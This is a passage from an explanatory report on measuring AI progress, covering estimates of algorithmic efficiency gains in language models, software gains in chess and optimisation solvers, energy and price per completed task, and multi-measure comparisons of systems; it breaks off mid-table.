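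In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI popularized measuring progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks the leading method for recognizing images. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they reimplemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2019. A doubling every two years would have given only an 11-fold improvement over those seven years.

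Epoch AI points out that the result depends on the target. Early models can reach an easy target with slightly more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, early models might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress. The factor of 44 applies to AlexNet's accuracy and may not apply to other accuracy levels.

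### How fast language models have become more efficient

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates for language models, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, or gains of about 2.8-, 4- and 3-fold a year. Their agreement is limited evidence because only the first comes from a statistical study of training runs. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is based on the prices of open models.

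Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to make a new estimate. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, developers can reach the same capability with compute lower by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

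The range across the three generations was 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. It is this wide because b includes whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year while training compute grew about 4.2-fold. With k at 0.20, compute accounts for about 0.29 of the 0.55 and methods for 0.26. With k at 0.12, as for Llama 3.1, compute accounts for only 0.17 and methods for 0.38. Dividing the methods' share by k widens the gap, so the estimated gain is less than fourfold a year in the first case and more than twentyfold in the second.

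Estimating k from all models at once gives a narrower range. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that the same confusion can arise within a single year. Estimates of algorithmic progress are too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, and too high if they use less than others.

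Ho and colleagues also tried to observe efficiency gains directly. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model to reach it, and then looked for later models that reached it with less compute. Across ten overlapping bands, the yearly gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this method less reliable than their main one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

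MIRI prefers direct observation because it uses more models and fewer assumptions. MIRI's analysis covers 80 models from 2023 to 2025, scored on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For each level of the index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
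| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median of the levels | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average of the levels | 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |

The weights in the last row are the analyst's own judgement. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

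MIRI uses "catch-up progress" to mean the rate at which others can match a capability after someone has reached it. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because once a strong model exists, developers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the strong model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, while MIRI included them. Including them seems right for predicting how soon a small company could copy today's best model, but it would greatly overestimate how fast the best models will improve.

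The wide spread across levels drew criticism in the comments under the MIRI post. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Leaving them out lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but hardly changed the median, and the commenter accepted that the claim was wrong. Other objections still apply. Developers may train newer models to do well on these particular tests, and newer models reason at length, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

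The method also tends to select errors, because it uses the model with the lowest compute at each level, and a figure that is far too low sets the record. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, before MIRI corrected the figures for a couple of models.

MIRI and the commenter made similar forecasts of how much compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier. MIRI forecast a twentieth of the original amount, and the commenter forecast about a thirteenth. I think the commenter was right about the method, but a gain of only threefold a year now looks too low for matching an existing model.

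"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for this gain, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with improvements in data over a similar period. The data went from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to much larger collections filtered for useful text by a trained classifier. On a reading they call naive, their result implies that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. Someone who knows every published method but lacks the data might therefore get much less than the estimated gain.

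### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training small language models with old and new methods.

They started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They first changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern model as a whole was only 7.9 times as efficient, so the effects of some improvements evidently overlap.

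They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017, at several sizes. Loss measures a language model's prediction errors, so lower is better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. These losses exclude the part that no model can remove.

A short calculation shows why the gap widens. For both designs the removable loss falls as a power of compute:

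loss = a × C^(−α)

The Transformer has a larger α, so its loss falls faster. If an LSTM uses compute C, a Transformer can match its loss with C/f, where

f = constant × C^(1 − α_LSTM/α_Transformer)

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so f grows with C and the gain can't be expressed as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies that f grows roughly as C^0.35, so ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.2 times as large.

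The other important change was in how developers split compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind found with Chinchilla that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations agree at the scales OpenAI had tested but differ at larger ones, so the gain from switching also depends on scale.

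At the scale typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gains are 352-fold from the new design, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, so two developers who adopted the same inventions would measure very different rates of progress if they worked at these two scales.

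The rate also depends on what the new models are compared with. If a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without inventing anything, its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows that the company has stopped finding better methods.

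A single yearly factor therefore can't describe a gain that depends on scale, and using one can distort a forecast. Suppose growth in compute slows from 4.1-fold to 2.7-fold a year and nobody invents anything new. If the 63% yearly gain over LSTMs were independent of compute, effective compute would grow 4.4-fold a year. If the gain instead scales with compute as C^0.35, it falls to about 41% a year, and effective compute grows only 3.8-fold. The earlier forecast of time horizons under slower compute growth treated the threefold yearly gain from algorithms as independent of compute. If some of that gain came from scale, horizons would grow more slowly than forecast.

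The estimate of 3,360 for 2023 is provisional. It extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest Transformers had 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but almost no time on large LSTMs, so with better settings LSTMs might scale better than they did in these experiments. The original figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and the difference could come from data, smaller improvements or errors in either study.

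The basic finding is better supported than the total, because the gap between the two designs widened within the range of the experiments. The finding also means that developers with little compute may overlook a method that will matter at large scale, because it may look unremarkable or even harmful in small tests.

### Chess programs and solvers

Outside neural networks, researchers can often separate the effects of hardware and software more directly, by timing old and new programs on the same machine or on machines from different years. They don't need to define a common operation, because the running time on a given machine reflects memory traffic and idle circuits as well as arithmetic.

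Chess shows how large the software gains can be. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post by hippke on the forum LessWrong, tested a modern version of Stockfish with reduced computing power. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The post estimates that Stockfish would play at the same level on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Overall, modern programs needed about a hundredth of the compute of older ones to play equally well.

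Stockfish's small neural network gives another estimate. With the network, the program searches about a fiftieth as many positions to play as well as it does with hand-written scoring. It searches at half the speed, so it takes about a twenty-fifth of the time. This estimate leaves out the compute for training the network, which the hand-written version didn't need.

Gains in chess programs also seem to depend on scale. According to the same LessWrong post, programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional programs do. A comparison on a 1994 processor would therefore understate how much neural networks have improved chess programs on a modern one.

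Solvers for planning problems give the clearest split. Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost for a delivery plan, subject to linear constraints. Mixed-integer programming also requires some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, which makes the problems much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period.

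| Type of problem | Faster hardware | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold |
| Mixed-integer | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold |

The algorithms improved by about 12% a year for linear problems and a little over 20% for mixed-integer ones. These rates are far below most estimates for language models, but not far below the roughly 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues' figure implies for language models trained with very little compute.

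The gains vary widely between problems, and Koch and colleagues say these averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms. New programs take seconds to solve many problems that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time, and the averages leave these out because no finite ratio can be calculated for them. Epoch AI's objection to the AlexNet result also applies here, because the measured gain depends on which problems are easy enough for the old method.

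*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. The modern solvers on old computers did at least as well, so two decades of better algorithms helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

Software has therefore brought large gains to all three techniques, but at quite different rates. We cannot use these studies to convert a 50-fold gain in mixed-integer programming into a gain for language models, because each factor compares a program with an older one for the same task.

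### What AI companies could report

Most of the uncertainty about language models comes from missing data. Developers often keep training compute secret, so MIRI had to leave out models without usable estimates, and Ho and colleagues had to rely on Llama. AI companies know exactly how much compute they used, and they routinely train the same design at several sizes.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report how much less compute they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance on tests, including tests of AI research itself. Ideally, the reports would cover training and inference separately. A company that trained its models less but had them reason for longer would then show a gain in training efficiency and a loss in inference efficiency. A sudden, lasting rise in efficiency could be a sign that AI systems were speeding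 up AI research.

One proposal is to report efficiency gains as a percentage reduction in compute. I prefer to report the factor, because a sixfold gain is an 83% reduction and a 57-fold gain is a 98% reduction, so percentages make the two look much closer than they are.

To get an accurate figure, a company might have to train extra models it would never sell. Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by focusing on the later stages of training, and they think incomplete estimates from existing runs would still be useful. Companies that are ahead might be more willing to publish than those that are behind, which would bias any voluntary average. Reporting only a total for the whole industry would reduce that problem.

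The measure has limits that better data wouldn't remove. It tracks how little compute companies need to reach a known level, so it could improve every year while the best score stayed the same. It also doesn't distinguish between gains from better algorithms, better data or simply larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite the work on LSTMs and Transformers as an example of gains that grow with scale. Companies could partly address this by reporting the gain at two or more training run sizes and naming the older method they used for comparison.

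## Energy and price per completed task

Compute measures how much work an AI system does, whereas energy use affects its operator's electricity bill and price is what its users pay. Energy and price are also better than operation counts for comparing techniques, because a chess program, a language model and a spiking chip all use energy that can be measured in joules, and each either completes a task or fails.

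### From attempts to completed tasks

Energy per completed task is the energy used in one attempt divided by the success rate. If a system uses 100 joules per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, it needs an average of five attempts, or 500 joules, per success. Price per completed task is likewise the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. For a language model, the price of an attempt is the number of tokens times the price per token.

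A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per completed task. Suppose a new model charges half as much per token as an old one, uses ten times as many tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 20%. Each attempt costs five times as much, so each completed task costs 25% more on average, counting failed attempts.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 1 | 0.5 |
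| Tokens per attempt | 1 | 10 |
| Price per attempt | 1 | 5 |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Price per completed task | 5 | 6.25 |

A completed task now costs 25% more. A tenfold increase in tokens is realistic. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, AI agents use roughly fifteen times as many tokens per request as people do.

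The new model may still be the better choice, because somebody has to check each answer. If a check costs c, the full price per completed task is (price per attempt + c) / success rate. When c is 2 units, the old model costs 15 units per completed task and the new one 8.75. The new model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than a third of a unit. Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* argues that buyers should count the total cost of a problem that stays solved, including corrections and repeat contacts.

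The formula gives an average over many tasks, not the energy or money needed to complete a particular one, because an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. A system that always solves one task in five, and never solves the other four however often it tries, also averages 500 joules per success.

### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

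In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's average accuracy by the average power the chip draws while answering. They wanted to know how much of today's AI use could move from data centres to models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. They tested more than 20 such models on about a million questions, using eight kinds of chip. Half the questions were real requests to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT requests, an answer counted as a success if a language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's.

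The table shows the best model and chip chosen for each year. The last row shows average power, calculated by dividing the success rate by accuracy per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Percentage points per watt | 0.079 | 0.180 | 0.418 |
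| Average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips, which match the rise in the success rate and the fall in power, respectively. The researchers note that the number of parameters a model uses for each token also affects power, so it is too simple to credit models with all the gain in accuracy and chips with all the saving in power, as the split appears to do.

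Accuracy per watt also ignores how long the chip takes to answer. Accuracy per joule corrects this, and it is simply one divided by energy per completed task. By this measure the improvement was 18-fold, so energy per completed task fell by 94%. The factor for models is still 3.1, but the factor for chips rises to 5.9 because newer chips also finish sooner. (One caption gives the period for this result as 16 months instead of two years.)

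Neither ratio shows whether a system is accurate enough for a given user. A system with 60% accuracy at 20 watts scores 3 percentage points per watt, while one with 90% accuracy at 100 watts scores 0.9. The first scores more than three times as high, but it fails a user who needs 85% accuracy. Three independent attempts by the first system would include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time, but that only helps a user who can tell which answer is correct.

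An extreme case shows the flaw. MMLU Pro, one of the tests in the study, has ten options per question, so a chip that guessed at random would get about 10% right. If it drew a hundredth of a watt, it would score 1,000 points per watt, about 2,400 times the 2025 record in the table.

The study's most quoted result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, but this counts a question as handled if at least one of more than 20 models answered it correctly. A user doesn't know in advance which model that will be, and the best single model answered only about 71% correctly.

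### A physical limit on the ratio

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, turns the ratio upside down and tries to connect it to physics:

Φ = P / I, where I = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

P is power, each p is the system's performance on one task, scored from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight for that task's difficulty. A lower Φ is better.

The weights let a hard task count for more than an easy one, but the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. Suppose a 10-watt system does only an easy task and a 60-watt system does both that task and a hard one. If the easy task has a weight of 1 and the hard task a weight of 3, the small system ranks higher because its Φ is lower, at 10 compared with 15. If the hard task has a weight of 9 instead, the large system's Φ falls to 6 and it ranks higher.

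Perrier also derives a lower bound for Φ from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. Suppose an algorithm needs at least N irreversible bit operations over a time τ, and real hardware uses F times the minimum energy. Perrier assumes that I can't exceed αN, where α is the useful performance gained per irreversible operation. Dividing power by I then gives

Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (ατ)

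The bound separates the gains engineers can make by reducing the hardware's waste, F, from those programmers can make by getting more performance from each operation, α. But Perrier gives no value of α for any real system, so the bound doesn't yield a number.

The assumption behind α is also doubtful. Perrier argues that planning is irreversible because it requires a system to merge or discard possible futures. But a reversible computer of the kind Bennett described could plan just as well with a very small N.

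### Koomey's trend

Engineers tracked computations per joule before anyone measured accuracy per joule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Koomey and others, which found that computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009. Over 63 years that is 42 doublings, or a factor of about 4.4 trillion. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit this trend with moving computing from mainframes to personal computers. They argue that personal computers only had to meet people's needs on the power available at a desk, not outperform mainframes.

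Gains in computing's energy efficiency have probably slowed. Gurses's comparison of ENIAC with El Capitan gives an improvement of about five-trillion-fold between 1950 and 2025, or one doubling every 1.8 years on average. Koomey's rate would have produced roughly the same improvement by 2009. The two studies cover different machines and count operations differently, so they can't give a reliable doubling time for recent years.

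Today's chips and their electricity supply use about 500,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the energy efficiency of ordinary computing can double about 19 more times. At one doubling every 1.8 years, that would take 34 years.

Koomey's trend does not account for changes in how much computation a task needs. Energy per completed task equals energy per operation times operations per attempt, divided by the success rate, and all three can improve together. An 18-fold gain in two years is a doubling about every six months, while Koomey's rate would have given a 2.5-fold gain over the same period.

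### What counts as the energy of a prompt

Published figures for the energy a prompt uses differ partly because they include different equipment. The first two rows below are Google's figures, reported by Bahi, for a typical text prompt to Gemini. The third uses Gurses's estimate that it takes about 2.3 units of primary energy to generate and deliver each unit of electricity that data centres use.

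| What the figure includes | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while they work on the prompt | 0.10 Wh |
| Supporting machines, idle capacity and cooling as well | 0.24 Wh |
| Fuel and other primary energy behind the electricity | About 0.55 Wh |

All three figures are for the same prompt, and the largest is more than five times the smallest. A company that switched from publishing the second row's figure to the first's could report a 58% saving without changing anything in its data centres.

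Outsiders usually can't measure the energy used by a company's data centre, so independent measurements usually cover only the chip. Chung and colleagues measured 95 joules, or 0.026 watt-hours, for an ordinary reply from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting only the GPU. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is about nine times as much. Multiplying Chung's figure by 2.4, the ratio of Google's two figures, gives about 0.06 watt-hours, which is still about a quarter of Google's figure. The remaining gap could come from differences in the models, the prompts or the number of users each chip serves at once.

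Even measurements of the chip alone don't always cover the same parts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the power of the whole device on Nvidia hardware but only the graphics part of Apple's chip. Some of the drop in power between their 2023 and 2025 systems may therefore come from the change in measurement method. They also warn that software readings of power can be wrong by 10% to 15%.

Efficiency depends even more on how many requests a chip handles together, because the chip can fetch a model's weights from memory once and use them for the whole batch. On data-centre chips, batches of 64 gave 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of single requests. Most of the study used single requests, which is realistic for a laptop but greatly understates a data centre's efficiency. Even on single requests, Nvidia's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule of Apple's M4 Max with the same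 models.

The researchers also simulated a day of 80.2 million questions, sending the easier ones to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to a large model in a data centre. When the system chose the right model 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. They attribute this saving mainly to the smaller models, not to local hardware. A company that ran the same small models in its data centre would probably save more energy.

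Training also uses energy, which has to be divided among all the answers the model ever gives. Sharma's figures imply that a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 83 gigawatt-hours. Divided among a trillion answers, which takes less than three years at a billion a day, that adds 0.08 watt-hours per answer. Divided among 100 billion, it adds 0.83 watt-hours, more than three times Google's figure for a prompt. Nobody knows the total number of answers until the model is retired, so any figure that includes training depends on a forecast of how much people will use the model.

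Training can account for most of the energy a specialized model uses per task. The Tiny Recursive Model trained for three days on four GPUs. At 700 watts per GPU, that took roughly 200 kilowatt-hours, or 200 watt-hours per puzzle if the model solves a thousand puzzles.

### Spiking chips and GPUs on the same job

Perrier assumes that ordinary processors are the least efficient hardware, GPUs are more efficient and brain-like chips are the most efficient. The results of measured comparisons depend heavily on which energy use is counted.

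In one setting of the image-reconstruction test by Kasenbacher and colleagues, Loihi 2 used 3.5 joules over 5.5 seconds and the GPU used 15 joules over 0.1 seconds, not counting idle power. If each machine also drew x watts of idle power while it worked, the totals would be 3.5 + 5.5x joules for Loihi 2 and 15 + 0.1x joules for the GPU. The GPU would then use less energy for the job if x were above about 2.1 watts. A GPU system usually idles at a higher power than a small chip, but even if the GPU system idled at 50 watts, Loihi 2 would use less energy only if its own idle power were below 3 watts.

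The result changes again if both machines must stay on between jobs, as in a sensor waiting for an event. Both use power while they wait, so the machine with the lower idle power gains an advantage that grows with the waiting time. Spiking chips are therefore better suited to devices that spend most of their time waiting than to data centres that are always busy.

SpiNNaker2's eightfold energy saving was measured against a GPU working on one item at a time. Data-centre chips got a larger gain, 11- to 20-fold, from running language models in batches of 64, so SpiNNaker2's lead might disappear in a data centre. But the two results come from different tasks and don't show that a GPU would use less energy.

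In-memory chips do arithmetic where the weights are stored, which saves the energy of moving them. But analogue versions use energy to convert their signals into digital numbers. A comparison with a GPU is fair only if it counts that energy and both chips reach the same accuracy.

### The price of a fixed score

Prices partly avoid the boundary problem, because a seller has to cover the chips, cooling and electricity to stay in business. Stanford's AI Index compared prices for models that perform at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But this is a price per token, and newer models often use more tokens.

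Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated what it cost to run a whole test, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the token prices at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(s/(1 − s)) + ct

where s is the score, t is time in years, and e^(−c) is the factor by which the price falls each year at a fixed score. At a fixed score the number of correct answers is also fixed, so the price per correct answer falls at the same rate.

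The table gives the yearly fall, with 90% confidence intervals, for models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Open models are those any company can download and sell access to.

| Test | All models | Open models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
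| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models |

The software result is consistent with no fall in price. The rate of decline also varied with the score. The price of achieving a score in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because the record score keeps rising. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the best available score costs ten times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high inference cost of any one capability may not last. At the rates in the table, an ability that costs $100 per use at launch would cost roughly $9 to $21 a year later.

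Some of the progress on tests therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year across the models in the table's first row, but only 2.0-fold at a fixed cost. This gap was smaller on the other two tests. It also disappeared on GPQA Diamond when the researchers looked only at the record-holders, but there were just seven of them.

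In September 2026, Epoch AI made a similar estimate, that the price was falling 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes the method, which uses the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests in mathematics, science and games. In one example, an answer at a fixed level on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 with an OpenAI model in early 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

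The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. The decline averages 66% a quarter when a model first reaches the score, which would be about 75-fold over a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or a little under fivefold a year. A forecast that applied the first rate to an old capability would greatly overstate the decline.

Epoch AI also compares AI with other technologies, whose prices fell much more slowly. DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper a year and computing 1.51 times. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because the AI figures track the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model, while the others are market prices for fairly uniform products. The AI series also covers only about three years, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series stops in 2001.

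### The average price across the market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how fast prices have fallen across all the models on sale. Statistical agencies usually track the price of each software product over its life, but this method misses most of the change in AI. If a company launches a better model at $10 and keeps selling the old one at $10, neither price has changed, but buyers can get a better model for the same money.

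Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its scores on 64 tests and measured how prices changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Tracking each model's own price over time gives a fall of only 7% a year. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the fall at constant capability, and that price didn't fall at all in the last seven months.

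A fall of 40% a year is far smaller than the fivefold to thirteenfold falls above. Zhu gives every listed price equal weight, including old and overpriced models, while the other studies follow the best deals. The prices buyers actually pay probably fall at a rate somewhere in between, since few buyers switch models every month.

The result also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that models may have seen six of the older tests during training. Removing these tests left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but slowed the estimated fall in price in most versions of the calculation. Prices at constant capability depend on how far apart models are on the scale as well as on their order, and those distances are the least certain part of any capability index.

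It is unclear from Zhu's data whether the price per completed task rose or fell. Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks, then fitted the trend over windows of different lengths.

| Window | Months covered | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
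| 13 months | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A 13-month window needs 13 months of data before it gives its first result, so that series begins later and its yearly rate comes from only four monthly changes. The token counts are a bigger weakness because they date from July and August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the series can't show changes in how many tokens a model uses.

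The first version of Zhu's paper reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu withdrew that result in the revision, so it is no longer evidence that AI work isn't getting cheaper. Zhu's data also don't contradict the steep price falls at fixed scores, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options.

### Prices and costs

A price also includes the seller's profit or loss, so it can fall without any technical improvement. Gundlach and colleagues use open models to separate changes in profit from technical improvement. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divide the fall in price for all models by the fall for open models. The result is a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics test, which they interpret as shrinking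 profit margins.

They then divide the fall for open models by the gain from cheaper hardware, and attribute the remaining improvement of about threefold a year to better algorithms, counted broadly to include better training data. They treat a 30% yearly improvement in hardware as a 30% fall in cost, but 30% more computation per dollar lowers the cost by only 23%. Correcting this raises their estimate from about 3.2 to 3.6 times a year.

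Margins could also explain why prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's suggestion, which Epoch AI didn't test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. Prices can also be below cost, since a company may sell at a loss for years to win customers.

Electricity can explain very little of the fall in price. The 2,192 joules that Chung and colleagues measured for a science answer cost about $0.00006 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 0.02% of the $0.30 that a comparable answer cost in early 2025. Even if the OpenAI model used a hundred times as much energy, electricity would have been only 2% of its price. At $0.0004 per answer, 2,192 joules would be about 15% of the price, so energy efficiency matters more to sellers as prices fall.

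Whether AI is cheap enough to use usually depends on what a person would cost to do the same work. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, estimates that leading models attempt tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. But half of those attempts fail, and if a person has to redo them, the total rises to 53% of the cost of doing everything by hand, excluding the cost of checking. Making the AI free would lower that to 50%, while raising its success rate to 80% at the same price would lower it to 23%.

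## Comparing unlike techniques on several measures

Energy and price leave out much of what it takes to build and run an AI system, such as the data it learned from and the people who supervised it. In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made this complaint about the usual chart of AI progress, which plots performance against time. They listed eight resources that a system may need:

- data
- knowledge, such as rules or features that experts write into the system
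- software
- hardware
- manipulation, their term for hands-on human work such as teaching a robot
- computation
- network facilities
- time

Performance is the ninth dimension. The categories overlap, because a collection of labelled photographs is data but somebody also had to label it.

They then checked what researchers had reported about 25 game-playing systems, five from DeepMind's AlphaGo family and 20 that play Atari video games. By their count, the papers covered hardware for none of the 25, and fully reported computation for only three of the Atari systems.

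A technique can also shift work onto other people. When a company replaces its call-centre staff with voice recognition, its wage bill falls but its customers spend more time on the phone, and no benchmark measures that time.

### Dominance and the frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are three invented systems:

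| System | Tasks completed | Energy per attempt | Price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40 Wh | $0.20 |
| B | 60% | 5 Wh | $0.10 |
| C | 55% | 8 Wh | $0.40 |

B dominates C, since it completes more tasks with less energy and at a lower price, so C isn't on the frontier. A doesn't dominate C, because A uses five times as much energy. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. If C's developers raised its success rate to 65%, C would join them, but a chart of record scores wouldn't show the improvement because C still wouldn't hold the record on any measure.

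Someone who owns both A and B can send half the tasks to each and get 75% success for an average of 22.5 watt-hours and $0.15 per task. A new system with 74% success at 23 watt-hours and $0.16 per task would add a point to the frontier but wouldn't help that person much. It would help someone who would rather maintain one system than two.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues could estimate three dimensions for the AlphaGo family: playing strength, computation, and the strength of the human players a system had learned from. AlphaGo Zero dominates the early version AlphaGo Fan on these dimensions because it plays better, needed less computation and learned from no human games. AlphaZero wasn't on the frontier, but they call it a breakthrough because it plays chess and shogi in addition to Go, a generality that none of the three dimensions measures.

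### Two reasonable sets of weights, two winners

To combine the measures into one score, we need a common scale and a weight for each measure. A simple method is to score the systems on each measure from 0 for the worst in the group to 1 for the best, with the others placed proportionally in between. The last two columns show the totals for two sets of weights.

| System | Success | Energy | Price | Weights 60%, 20%, 20% | Equal weights |
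|---|---|---|---|---|---|
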